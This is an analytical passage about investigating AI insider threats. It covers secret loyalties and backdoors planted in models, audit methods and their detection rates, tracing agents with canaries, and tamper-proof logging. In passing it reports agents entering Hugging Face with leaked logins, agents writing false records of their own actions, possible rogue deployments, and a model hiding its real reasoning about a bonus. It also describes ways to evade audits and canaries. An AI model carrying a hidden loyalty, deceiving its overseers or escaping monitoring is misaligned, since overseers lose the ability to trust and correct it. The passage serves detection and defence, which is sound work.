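A camera can show a person reaching behind a television, but most evidence of tampering with a model would be digital and would usually identify only an account. Investigators could once assume that an account's activity came from its owner or from a thief who had the password. Now it may also come from an AI agent working under the owner's login.

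This undermines the baseline. Imagine an engineer who opens about 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and a system that raises an alert at three standard deviations above the mean:

40 + 3 × 10 = 70 files

The engineer then starts using an agent. On busy days it opens thousands of files and on others none, so the account now averages 800 a day with a standard deviation of 600. Once the system has learned this as normal, the threshold is

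800 + 3 × 600 = 2,600 files

A theft of 500 files in a day would once have been 46 standard deviations above the engineer's average, but it is now below average if the agent is idle that day. Working hours are also a less useful signal, because an agent can work through the night.

Before the baseline adjusts, the agent triggers false alarms. If agents cause the detector to flag 10% of honest accounts instead of 1%, the company with 5,000 staff gets about 500 false alarms instead of 50, and fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. The security team will be tempted to write exceptions for agents. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that such exceptions accumulate in sets of detection rules and tend to stay. A thief could then use an exception written for an agent months earlier to avoid detection, and a senior executive who controls the monitoring could order a new one.

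When an alert does deserve attention, it doesn't reveal whether the employee, the agent or a thief acted. Other records can help:

| Record | Employee acted | Employee's agent acted | Thief acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's log | No matching command | The command, and the instructions before it | No matching command, unless the thief used the agent |
| Machine used | Usually the employee's own | Wherever the agent runs | Often an unfamiliar one |
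| Door records and cameras | May place the employee at the machine | Employee could be anywhere | Employee may be somewhere else |

These expectations can be wrong. A thief can work through the employee's own laptop, and the thief may be another AI system, as when OpenAI's agents used leaked logins to get into Hugging Face. Alibaba's method of matching times works less well if the employee's agent runs all day, because any alert will then come while the agent is running. The investigator then has to find the command that set off the alert in the agent's log.

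Finding the command would show that the agent acted, but the employee may have asked it to. The best evidence is then the instructions given before the command. "Copy these files to my drive" is an order, whereas "get this working by Monday" lets the agent decide how. A guilty employee could use the vaguer wording on purpose, or type a command by hand and blame the agent. That excuse is hard to disprove if the company doesn't record the agent's actions separately from the employee's.

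The OpenAI case includes this kind of evidence. A court filing alleges that the engineer used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The complaint also mentions queries about meeting rooms and calendars. An agent arranging a business trip might make similar queries without being told to. Nobody has suggested that this happened here, but in a case with no camera footage, investigators would need to know whether a person had typed the queries.

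Broad access makes unusual behaviour even harder to recognise. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects unrelated to their work. Its size and complexity may once have deterred snooping, but agents can now search through it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, strictly controlled repositories and that the model weights are not in the shared one. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers are calling for tighter controls on what employees can access. Those controls would also limit the agents, as long as an agent never has more access than the person it works for.

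A trap like the camera behind the television is also harder to set for an account shared with an agent. A company can plant a decoy file that no employee has reason to open and see who opens it. But an agent might open it without planning to steal anything, since many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face explored whatever they found.

Separation of duties needs rethinking for the same reason. Suppose one engineer's agent writes a change to the training code and a second engineer's agent approves it. Both engineers' names appear in the record, so an investigator might conclude that two people read the change, though perhaps neither did.

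## Audits for hidden loyalty to a person or organisation

When an engineer's agent copies files or changes code, an investigator can look for the instruction that came before. If somebody has trained a secret loyalty into the model, there may be no instruction around the time of the harm, because that person shaped the model's behaviour months earlier. Investigators then have to examine the model itself and any surviving records of its training.

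*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper by Kwon and colleagues, describes secret loyalties along two dimensions, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. *Activation breadth* is the range of situations in which the loyalty takes effect, from a single password to any moment the model judges suitable. *Action-space breadth* is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one fixed action to whatever it thinks would help its principal. Some invented examples:

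| | One fixed action | Actions the model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts only on a narrow trigger** | Inserts a particular security flaw after a password | Helps the principal in any way it can, but only after a password |
| **Acts whenever it sees an opening** | Recommends the principal's company as a supplier | Slants advice, withholds information or tampers with the next model |

The narrowest kind of hidden loyalty is an ordinary *backdoor*, a fixed response to a fixed trigger. Security researchers have tools that search for such triggers, but *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* notes that a broad loyalty has no fixed trigger to find. However, a broadly loyal model has to consider on every task whether to act on its loyalty, which may leave traces in its reasoning or internal activity even when it doesn't act. A narrow loyalty leaves fewer traces but is also less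 useful to the person or organisation it serves.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first published models with a secret loyalty. That loyalty is narrow, and a coup would probably need a broader one, so their results apply only partly to that case.

### Why a planted loyalty might be easier to find

Some researchers argue that a planted loyalty should be easier for investigators to find than an aim that arose by accident. One reason is that tampering can leave traces in the training data or the code's change history that an accident would not.

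The trail is only as reliable as the records, though, and a senior culprit may be able to alter them or pass the change off as routine work. The tampering may also be undetectable in the training data. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment in which researchers removed every overt reference to the United Kingdom from a set of training data, and a model trained on it still came to favour the country. Even a checker that knew exactly how the attack worked could not stop it. However, the model only named the UK as its favourite country, and nobody has shown that a strategic loyalty can be planted this way. A loyalty also seems to take more data to train than a backdoor, which would give an inspector more to find. Lamerton and Roger's loyalty needed far more examples than a backdoor they trained for comparison.

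Another argument is that a hidden loyalty has few plausible principals, whereas an accidental aim could be almost anything. One rough estimate is about 25 top officials and AI executives, or 500 to 2,000 people if the list includes every insider with access to training. But each name takes a lot of testing, because auditors can tell favouritism from random variation only by comparing many scenarios. The real principal may also be missing from the list, for instance if the loyalty is to a front company or to whoever holds a certain office.

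A loyal model that takes orders must also be able to recognise its principal, perhaps by a password, private knowledge or writing style. Investigators could impersonate the principal and watch what the model does, which is promising if they can work out how the model identifies its principal. But some loyal models need no contact with their principal. Lamerton and Roger's models, for example, help a politician by encouraging that politician's extreme supporters.

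Finally, someone who can tamper with one developer's models probably can't tamper with everyone's, so models from other companies could check the suspect model's work. Accidental misalignment, by contrast, might affect all of them at once, since the companies train their models in similar ways. Checking one company's model against others fails if one company is far ahead of the rest, or if a state has agents inside several. The results are also hard to interpret. Grok and GPT picked opposite parties in most of Convovo's election contests, but that didn't show that anyone had planted a preference in either. A narrow loyalty would cause no disagreement until something triggered it.

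The main weakness in all these arguments is that a culprit, unlike a training accident, can study the audit and train the model to pass it, as Davidson warned. *AI Integrity* (2026) also warns that adversaries could design backdoors to evade detection. The culprit needs some test to confirm that the loyalty works, so a test that reveals it must exist, but the auditor, unlike the culprit, may not know what to look for.

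### Lamerton and Roger's test of detection

Lamerton and Roger's paper, published in May 2026, measures how much that knowledge matters. They gave three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) a secret loyalty to a particular politician, whom they don't name. When a user shows extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encourages the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaves normally. At every size, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most one in 40 conversations that lacked the right conditions.

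They then audited the models with five *black-box* methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. Auditors asked the model about the loyalty directly, wrote the beginning of its answer, wrote the beginning of its supposedly private scratchpad, had it continue a text outside the chat format, or let it write both sides of a conversation. Each method produced 30 answers per model at each of five levels of knowledge.

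| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate for any method and model size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus what sets this loyalty off | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal's name | 17% |
| 5 | Both the name and what sets it off | 33% |

These methods found nothing when auditors did not have the name of the person or organisation. A model with a hidden loyalty is therefore about as likely to pass such an audit as an ordinary model (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so a pass should not reassure anybody. An executive who had planted the loyalty could commission such an audit, confident that the model would pass, and publish the result.

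The 17% is more encouraging than it looks, because it is a rate per answer. It means that the 7-billion-parameter model revealed its loyalty in 5 of 30 answers to direct questions. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance, the probability of at least one success in 30 would be

1 − 0.83³⁰ ≈ 99.6%

But the auditor would also have to recognise a true admission. Models under leading questions often invent hidden loyalties to go along with the questioner. Across all the models and levels, an AI judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but when the researchers checked them by hand, only 71 did. The researchers could tell because they knew exactly what they had planted. An auditor who knew only the name would have trouble telling a real admission from an invented one.

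Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. Its scores did not reliably distinguish loyal models from untrained ones at the first four levels. At level 5 the researchers labelled the transcripts by hand and saw the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the three trained models. However, the smallest model looked loyal in 70% of audits *before* anyone had trained it to be, compared with 40% afterwards. Taken at face value, the likelihood ratio for that model is

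0.40 / 0.70 ≈ 0.57

so a transcript that looked loyal would be slight evidence that the model was *not* loyal. With only 20 audits of each version, the difference between them may be chance. The untrained model was perhaps just bad at refusing extreme requests, whomever they helped.

### Training data and the 2025 auditing game

Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the conversations that taught the loyalty (the "poisoned" ones) into ordinary ones in three proportions, and the loyalty survived in all three. They then drew 100 conversations from each mixture and had another AI model rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. The table shows how many of the conversations rated 5 were poisoned. The likelihood ratios are calculated from these counts.

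| Poisoned share of the data | Top-rated conversations that were poisoned | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 5 of 7 | 17.5 |
| 6.25% | 3 of 5 | 22.5 |
| 3.125% | 1 of 3 | 15.5 |

In the first row, the odds that a random conversation is poisoned are 1 to 7. Among top-rated conversations they are 5 to 2, so the ratio is

(5/2) / (1/7) = 17.5

The ratios are similar in all three rows, although the counts are tiny. This suggests that the ratings were less often right in the more diluted mixtures mainly because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. Greater dilution could still make the method impractical. If one conversation in 100,000 were poisoned, a ratio of 20 would give about 5,000 false alarms for each true one. The poisoned conversations tested here also openly encouraged violence. Data that taught a model to flatter a minister's policies would be much harder to spot.

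In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, researchers gave a model a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), and here too, finding the training data that had implanted the objective helped auditors to identify it. According to Lamerton and Roger, direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, but a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable features could recover the objective. In another 2025 game, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

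The auditing game did not involve loyalty to a person, and its organisers had no reason to doctor the data they supplied. In an investigation of a power grab, the suspect might control the data, so investigators would again need copies that the suspect could not alter.

### Looking inside the model

*AI Integrity* recommends combining data inspection with *white-box* tests, which examine a model's internal workings, and running them throughout training instead of only at the end. Lamerton and Roger did not try any white-box methods. Other researchers published mixed results in 2026, few of which concern loyalty.

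*AuditBench* is the broadest comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, one of them a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool, which used a helper model to generate many varied texts for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58%. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on those trained more strongly against confessing.

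One of the 14 behaviours was close to loyalty to an organisation. The model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when a tool made the model write the *user's* messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then uncovered the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This is encouraging because the investigator did not start with the name of the favoured organisation. Lamerton and Roger's auditors tried a similar method and found nothing without a name to start from, so the method won't expose every loyalty. *AuditBench* also counts one right guess in ten as a success, which is too generous a standard if each guess is an accusation against somebody.

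Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, developed a method that requires no guess about the hidden behaviour:

1. Take the suspect model and a public model assumed to be clean.
2. Train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
3. Give both models a wider set of prompts and see where their internal activity differs most.

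Ordinary prompts seldom involve the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour without the hidden part, and the two differ most on prompts at or near the trigger. The researchers scored how well the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts pointed to the trigger, with 1 as a perfect ranking. The ranking scored 0.74 for a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, compared with about 0.01 for a random ranking. It scored 0.32 for a backdoor that slanted policy advice only for users who claimed to work for the federal government. That is still far better than chance, but an auditor would have to read more innocent prompts to find this backdoor.

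Another test involved a culprit who knew the audit method and trained the suspect model to keep its internal workings close to the clean model's. This training did not hide the backdoor without also weakening it. This is one of the few direct tests against an informed adversary, but it covers only one evasion strategy, and the adversary didn't know which prompts the auditor would use, as an insider might.

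Two other methods train the suspect model, or a copy of its behaviour, a little further. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small share of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the hidden behaviour learns it more readily than one that doesn't. The method distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from an ordinary one, but the pro-Russian model was not among the seven. The auditor also has to guess the behaviour, so a loyalty audit would presumably need a separate set of examples for each suspected principal.

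Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained new "student" models to imitate *AuditBench* models, including the pro-Russian one. The students picked up the hidden behaviours more readily than the habit of concealing them. Under the most direct questioning, the originals admitted their behaviour in 22% of answers on average, and the students in 65% at the stage when they admitted it most often. Students of an ordinary model almost never made such admissions for 12 of the 14 behaviours, so the training was not simply producing false confessions. But the increase largely disappeared when the student came from a different base model, or when the original had been through the stronger training against confession, which a culprit who had read the paper would choose.

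### Matched controls by name

A model can look loyal to someone without having been trained to be, so an auditor needs to repeat the test with another person's name as a matched control. A loyal model should favour one name, while a model that goes along with extreme users will do so for anyone.

Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, using the five static methods and full knowledge of the loyalty. The model revealed the loyalty in 9 of 50 attempts (18%) with the true principal's name, and appeared loyal in two to four of 50 (4% to 8%) with each of four substitutes. These counts are small, so the statistical uncertainty is considerable. In a Petri audit at level 5, three of the four scores also separated the true principal from the substitutes. When the auditors knew the name but not what triggered the loyalty, the Petri scores showed no meaningful difference.

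These figures can be turned into a rule for flagging a name. Suppose innocent names produce an apparent loyalty in 6% of attempts and the real principal in 18%. If an auditor makes 50 attempts per name and flags any name with at least seven hits, the rule will catch the real principal about 82% of the time and flag an innocent person about 3% of the time. The likelihood ratio is

0.82 / 0.03 ≈ 27

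which is strong evidence about one person whom investigators already had reason to suspect.

The choice of substitutes affects what an audit finds. Lamerton and Roger also made a less selective version of the 7-billion-parameter model, which acted on its loyalty in 77% of suitable conversations about its principal but also in 19% of those about other politicians. It favoured those who resembled the principal politically, one of them in 9 of 17 conversations, but another politician in none of 11. An auditor whose list included the first politician but not the real principal would probably have named the wrong person. Substitutes who are politically close to the principal can reveal this spillover, and more distant ones can show whether the model favours a whole political camp.

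### The cost of testing many names

Testing a whole list of names creates the same problem as screening all of a company's staff for malicious insiders. If a test wrongly flags 5% of innocent people, the expected number of false alarms is

25 names × 0.05 ≈ 1

2,000 names × 0.05 = 100

Now suppose the list contains exactly one real principal, whom the test flags 80% of the time, and the auditor uses new questions to retest everyone flagged.

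| | 25 names | 2,000 names |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms after the first test | 1.2 | 100 |
| Share of flagged names that are the real principal | 40% | 0.8% |
| False alarms after the repeat | 0.06 | 5 |
| Share of names flagged twice that are the real principal | 91% | 11% |

Two rounds would be enough for the short list, but the long one would need more. The calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random. If the model treats a famous politician differently because there is so much text about that person, the same false alarm will return in every round. Even if the model is not loyal to anyone, testing 25 names once would have a 72% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

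Each test also costs time and computing power. Lamerton and Roger suggest checking every combination of a possible principal and a possible activation condition, with perhaps 20 Petri conversations for each. With 50 possible conditions, that would be

25 × 50 × 20 = 25,000 conversations

for the short list and two million for the long one. They conclude that even a moderately broad search by brute force is impractical, and recommend starting with the likeliest candidates. Investigators could get those from other evidence, such as who had access to the training data or whose computing projects grew without explanation. But the same evidence can't then count a second time as independent support for the audit's result.

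### What a positive result proves

An audit that survives these checks shows whom the model favours, but not who caused the loyalty or whether the favoured person knew about it. Lamerton and Roger, for example, made their models loyal to a politician who, as far as anyone knows, had no part in it. A rival could do the same to frame a chief executive. A careful culprit might plant a crude loyalty to somebody else for the auditors to find.

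The favouritism might also be accidental, as Grok's searches for Musk's opinions probably were. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) suggests that a model can start to favour someone just because it reports to them. Leading AI models gave business advice while reporting to either a chief executive or an audit function. The chief executive's personal stakes shifted their recommendations more when they reported to the chief executive. In one comparison across four models, the stakes shifted recommendations by 9.7 percentage points. Warning the models that the executive's $250,000 bonus was a conflict of interest cut this to 1.9 points.

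In one trial, the model worked out the effect on the bonus in its reasoning trace, but justified its advice by execution risk and near-term returns. There was no sign that anyone had trained it to leave out its real considerations, although such concealment would normally be a reason to suspect that somebody had planted the loyalty. Auditors can check whether this kind of favouritism is tied to the job or the person by making someone else chief executive in the test.

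To trace the loyalty to a culprit, investigators would need to find the data or code that produced it, establish who added it, and rule out an AI agent working under that person's login. Whether the principal knew is a separate question. A principal who had used a secret password, or had quietly asked for their name to be left off the auditors' list, would struggle to claim ignorance.

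## Proposals for logs, agent identifiers and forensic access

An audit can show whom a model favours, but investigators need records to find out who made it that way or whether anyone gave it an order. They would want at least five kinds of record, each of which has mattered in a real case.

| Record | What it should contain | A case in which it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Every message, persona file and scheduled task that reached the agent, with sender and time | Outsiders never saw the operator's messages to MJ Rathbun |
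| Model and prompt | The exact model version, its system prompt and any documents it retrieved | xAI's published prompts lacked a passage that xAI partly blamed for Grok's behaviour |
| Agent and credential | Which agent acted, under a login of its own | OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face with other people's logins |
| Approval | Who or what approved the action, and what they saw first | People approved GTG-1002's attacks, but agents approved one another's at Hugging Face |
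| Earlier changes | Who altered the training data, code, weights or prompt, and who reviewed the change | ByteDance accused an intern of altering training code |

The records are much more useful if they share a session number. An investigator can then start from the harmful action, look up the credential used, find the agent's session and read the instructions that came before. If another agent sent those instructions, the investigator repeats the search for that agent, until the search reaches a person or an agent that nobody had told to act. A company that logs its agents' commands but not the messages between them would be unable to trace an instruction back to the agent that sent it.

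### Tracing an agent to an account

The victim of an unknown agent can't even begin this search. The victim sees what the agent does, and the company that serves the model knows which account is paying, but neither can match the two. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose connecting them with a *canary*, a distinctive piece of information that the agent reads and passes on to its model:

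1. An authorised body, such as a police force, puts the canary where the agent will read it, for instance in a reply to one of its messages.
2. It notes when the agent read the canary.
3. It asks the companies that serve models to search their logs for the canary around that time.
4. Each company produces a ranked list of matching sessions, then acts on the accounts itself or passes the list back.

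The simplest canary is an invented reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19. In the tests, a search found every code that reached the model. An operator can defeat this search by having software reword everything before the model sees it. For operators who are hiding, the researchers instead plant a secret combination of ordinary traits, such as a caller's mood and way of speaking. The company then looks for sessions that contain enough of those traits. The table shows the results with five traits planted.

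| Setting | Traits needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unrelated sessions that also matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking agent | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of possible traits and rewrites any that turn up. It works well against five traits in a conversation but less well against nine, where the company still found 84.7% of sessions. It also doubled the length of the messages and lost 28% of the names in them. The operator can also discard every input that contains too many of the listed traits. But the operator doesn't know which traits were planted, and in one test would have had to discard 84% of ordinary conversations. That would ruin a scammer's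 business, but someone who needs an agent for a few important tasks might accept it.

False matches are a bigger problem than the percentages suggest, because a large company serves many sessions at once. If 20,000 conversations were active during the search, the company would find

20,000 × 0.015 = 300 false matches

along with, probably, the right one. With nine traits planted and six needed for a match, the false matches fall to about 40, but the chance of finding the right session also falls, to 79%. A second canary would shorten the list further, though perhaps not by much, since a long conversation that matches once by chance is likely to match again. The web pages and hacking sessions with planted traits were also longer than the ones without, which may have made the method look better than it is.

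A match identifies an account, which may be stolen. If the company still has the session, it can also read the agent's instructions, which an investigator needs most. The search can also work after the event. While the logs last, any unusual text the agent has already read, such as a strange filename on the victim's server, can serve as a canary. Chocron and colleagues assume an honest company that keeps logs, and they exclude agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. In July 2026, Hugging Face would have needed OpenAI to search its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

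### What investigators can establish with different access

Once investigators know whose agent it was, their conclusions depend on what they can examine. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary case, investigated by three parties, in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction.

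| Access | Investigator | Main evidence | Confidence about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (white-box) | The model's developer | Weights, training data and the code that produced them | High |
| Logs (grey-box) | The firm using the model | Prompts, retrieved documents and records of the agent's actions | Medium |
| Outside (black-box) | A regulator | Inputs, outputs and timing | Low |

The developer links the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The firm can show that a suspicious document in its database doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that its policy checks ran as configured. The regulator can show that the assistant misbehaves systematically, but can't show whether the cause is the model or something a person fed into it.

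This ranking fits the example because the fault was in the model. If an executive had ordered the assistant to push the product, the order would be in the firm's logs and the weights would look normal. Logs may therefore be enough to prove an order, but proving a planted loyalty also requires the training records. Even then, Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data give indications, not proof. Their ranking also measures access, not honesty, and the developer may itself be a suspect.

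Investigators should collect the shortest-lived evidence first. The full text a model processed usually disappears after each request unless somebody saves it, whereas training data can last for years. The lasting evidence often explains the most, but it tends to be accessible to the developer and not to the victim.

The model may also have changed. In the example, the regulator learns that the developer has already updated it, so nobody outside the company can test the version that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for *model version attestation*, a timestamped proof of which model, settings and retrieved documents produced a given output. They offer their procedure as a first draft, and nobody has evaluated it across real investigations.

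### Monitoring what people tell AI systems

Some researchers think that catching a secret loyalty could be simpler than this, because defenders mainly need to read what people tell the AI systems that do AI research. Planting a loyalty that survives later training is difficult, so a culprit would probably have an AI system do the work, and would have to give it instructions clear enough to direct a complicated job. A very capable AI system might hide its intentions from any monitor, but a person's instructions in ordinary language are much easier to understand.

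This seems right about a careless culprit, but a careful one could disguise the request. GTG-1002 divided its attacks into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. An executive could do the same by asking one week for an assistant that understands the leadership's priorities, and the next week for its conversations to be added to the training data. *AI-enabled coups* recommends reviewing patterns across many sessions together with each user's role and duties. That would help, but less so with engineers who shape a model's values, because they ask about changing those values every day. Disguising the request is also risky for the culprit, since a vague request may give the model the wrong loyalty. That risk will probably fall as models get better at inferring what a vague request means.

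The instruction may also never pass through a monitored system. The culprit could tell a trusted engineer in person, or use an open-weight model on a private laptop to prepare the training data and bring in the finished file. The company's logs would then show that a file arrived but not who ordered it, so monitoring would have to cover everything that enters training as well as the chats.

If an agent starts the work itself, there is no human message to find. In early 2026 METR examined agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) finds it plausible that these agents had a motive to launch a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents that operates without any human knowing) and could have done so.

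An empty chat log might then look like proof that the AI acted alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers find an incriminating message in 90% of human-directed cases and, by mistake or because of a forgery, in 2% of the others. If they find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

0.10 / 0.98 ≈ 0.10

which is 10 to 1 against human direction. Now suppose half of the culprits avoid the monitored systems. Reviewers find a message in only 45% of human-directed cases, and the ratio for finding nothing is

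0.55 / 0.98 ≈ 0.56

or less than 2 to 1. Finding a message is still strong evidence, with a ratio of 22.5. Monitoring people's instructions is therefore worth doing, but it is a much better way to catch a plotter than to clear one.

### Keeping records out of the suspect's control

All of this evidence loses value if the suspect can edit it. An *append-only log* lets people add entries but not change or delete them. One common design computes a fingerprint for each entry from its text and the previous fingerprint:

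fingerprint of entry 500 = H(entry 500, fingerprint of entry 499)

where H is a function that turns any text into a short string and is practically impossible to run backwards. If somebody alters entry 200, every fingerprint from 200 onwards changes. A chief executive who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so an outsider needs to receive the latest fingerprint regularly, perhaps every hour.

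An outsider who holds a log's fingerprint learns nothing about its contents, so this sacrifices almost no privacy or secrecy. But the fingerprint can only prove that somebody changed the log. It can't restore what they deleted or expose an entry that was false from the start, like some of those OpenAI's agents wrote about their own actions.

Full copies of the logs held outside the company would survive if the originals were deleted, but they would also give thieves another place to steal employees' messages, customers' data and unreleased research. A company could encrypt the copies and split the key among, for example, an auditor, a court and a board member, so that none of them could read the logs alone. An urgent investigation would then have to wait for them to agree.

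*AI-enabled coups* recommends sharing sensitive information about AI projects with many of each project's employees, and with government officials, legislators from all major parties and independent experts. Sharing it with only one government agency would be a poor choice if the head of government were the suspect.

Requiring two people to approve a sensitive action creates a witness as well as a record. *AI-enabled coups* suggests this for access to models without safeguards, and *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by the research organisation Apollo Research, points to the dual controls on nuclear weapons. It takes time, however. If a team makes 40 such requests a day and each takes ten minutes to check properly, somebody has to spend

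40 × 10 = 400 minutes

or nearly seven hours, on reviewing them. People with that job will be tempted to click "approve" or to give it to an agent. The second person also needs to be someone the first can't dismiss. *AI-enabled coups* wants security measures to hold even against the most senior executives, and admits that many of its measures could slow work down or create legal risk.

A spoken order may leave no record except in someone's memory, so investigators also depend on whistleblowers. *AI-enabled coups* recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation. Anthropic has proposed making it illegal for an AI company to lie about whether it follows its own safety framework, so that existing whistleblower laws would clearly apply. That would help only if the framework covered the misconduct. Whistleblowers may also expose secrets needlessly, by disclosing more than necessary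 or misreading an innocent project. A channel to people already cleared to see the material would reduce that risk. Whistleblowing will become less effective as AI systems replace the staff who might have noticed something wrong.

Someone also has to read the records. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes a board that could review internal use daily, recheck permissions after a near miss, and call in outside experts or even resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. The board could sit outside the company or within a government agency. Because it would also decide what to share with third parties, it would add little protection against a chief executive who had appointed it.

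A determined leader could abolish most of these arrangements. But an outsider who expects hourly fingerprints will notice if they stop, and the leader can't easily suppress that warning.

### What developers say they do

In 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* noted that AI companies did not appear to be monitoring their internal use of AI. By March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that reads each session after it ends, including the model's reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. The system looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with company rules. An agent that faithfully carried out an executive's plot would be acting as its user intended, so catching it would depend on the company rules and on whether the reviewers could act against that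 executive.

Anthropic has a more ambitious goal, which it calls "eyes on everything". By January 1, 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work, and AI systems that search them for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders. This would cover much of the chain in the first table. The public version of the goal does not name anyone outside the company who would hold the records. All full-time employees receive the unredacted version, which makes it harder for Anthropic to drop the goal quietly.

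*Previous goals* reports that Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic (the text passing in and out of its models) and has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. The signing has already caught one harmless glitch. The signing and the prototype cover much of what Dehghantanha and Homayoun ask for, but the prototype doesn't verify the prompt or retrieved documents, and Anthropic runs the check itself.

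Anthropic also tried reviewing a representative sample of its late-stage training data for conflicts with its published principles for Claude. It no longer does this routinely because the review found nothing its existing checks had missed. Stopping was a reasonable way to save effort on common mistakes, but the result is weaker evidence about a deliberate attack, since a sample can easily miss a few hundred poisoned examples among millions.

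Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a tamper-proof log records each time a staff member reads them. After 30 days Anthropic deletes the data, unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. That is enough time to investigate a hacking campaign, but if an agent acted in June on an order given in January, the record of the order would already be gone.

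Many companies objected even to 30 days, some because they have legal duties to protect clients' information. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which customers store the records in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and Anthropic's automated monitoring sends its warnings directly to the customers. Until this is ready, eligible customers can use some of the models with no retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

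OpenAI doesn't retain eligible business customers' prompts or responses, as its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a way to detect misuse across interactions while keeping this policy. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that the analysis runs on storage that the customer controls or has encrypted, and that OpenAI learns only the type of suspicious activity detected.

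These arrangements suit a bank worried about a dishonest trader, because the bank wants to catch the trader. They work badly if the customer is a ministry and the suspect is the minister. Under Anthropic's system, the ministry would hold the evidence and receive the warning. Under OpenAI's, OpenAI would know something was wrong but could not read the order. Both systems would also make Chocron and colleagues' search harder, since the AI company could no longer look through the text by itself. Keeping a fingerprint of the customer's log outside the customer's control would restore some of the lost assurance without exposing any client's data.

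Outside reviewers sometimes see records that companies keep private. When METR assessed the four companies' agents, it had non-public information about how the companies used their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the companies took part voluntarily, and the assessment covered one month. Anthropic has since promised to embed independent evaluators with deeper access.

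### An agent transfers control of a system at night

An invented case shows how much each record can change the conclusion. At 2:10 one morning, an AI agent in a minister's office transfers control of the national emergency-alert system to a new account. Either a person caused this, by ordering it or by tampering with the model, or the agent did it on its own. The investigator starts with even odds. The ratios are also invented, and each takes the earlier records into account.

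| Record | What it shows | Likelihood ratio for a person | Chance that a person was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert system's log | The minister's agent made the transfer under its own login | 1 | 50% |
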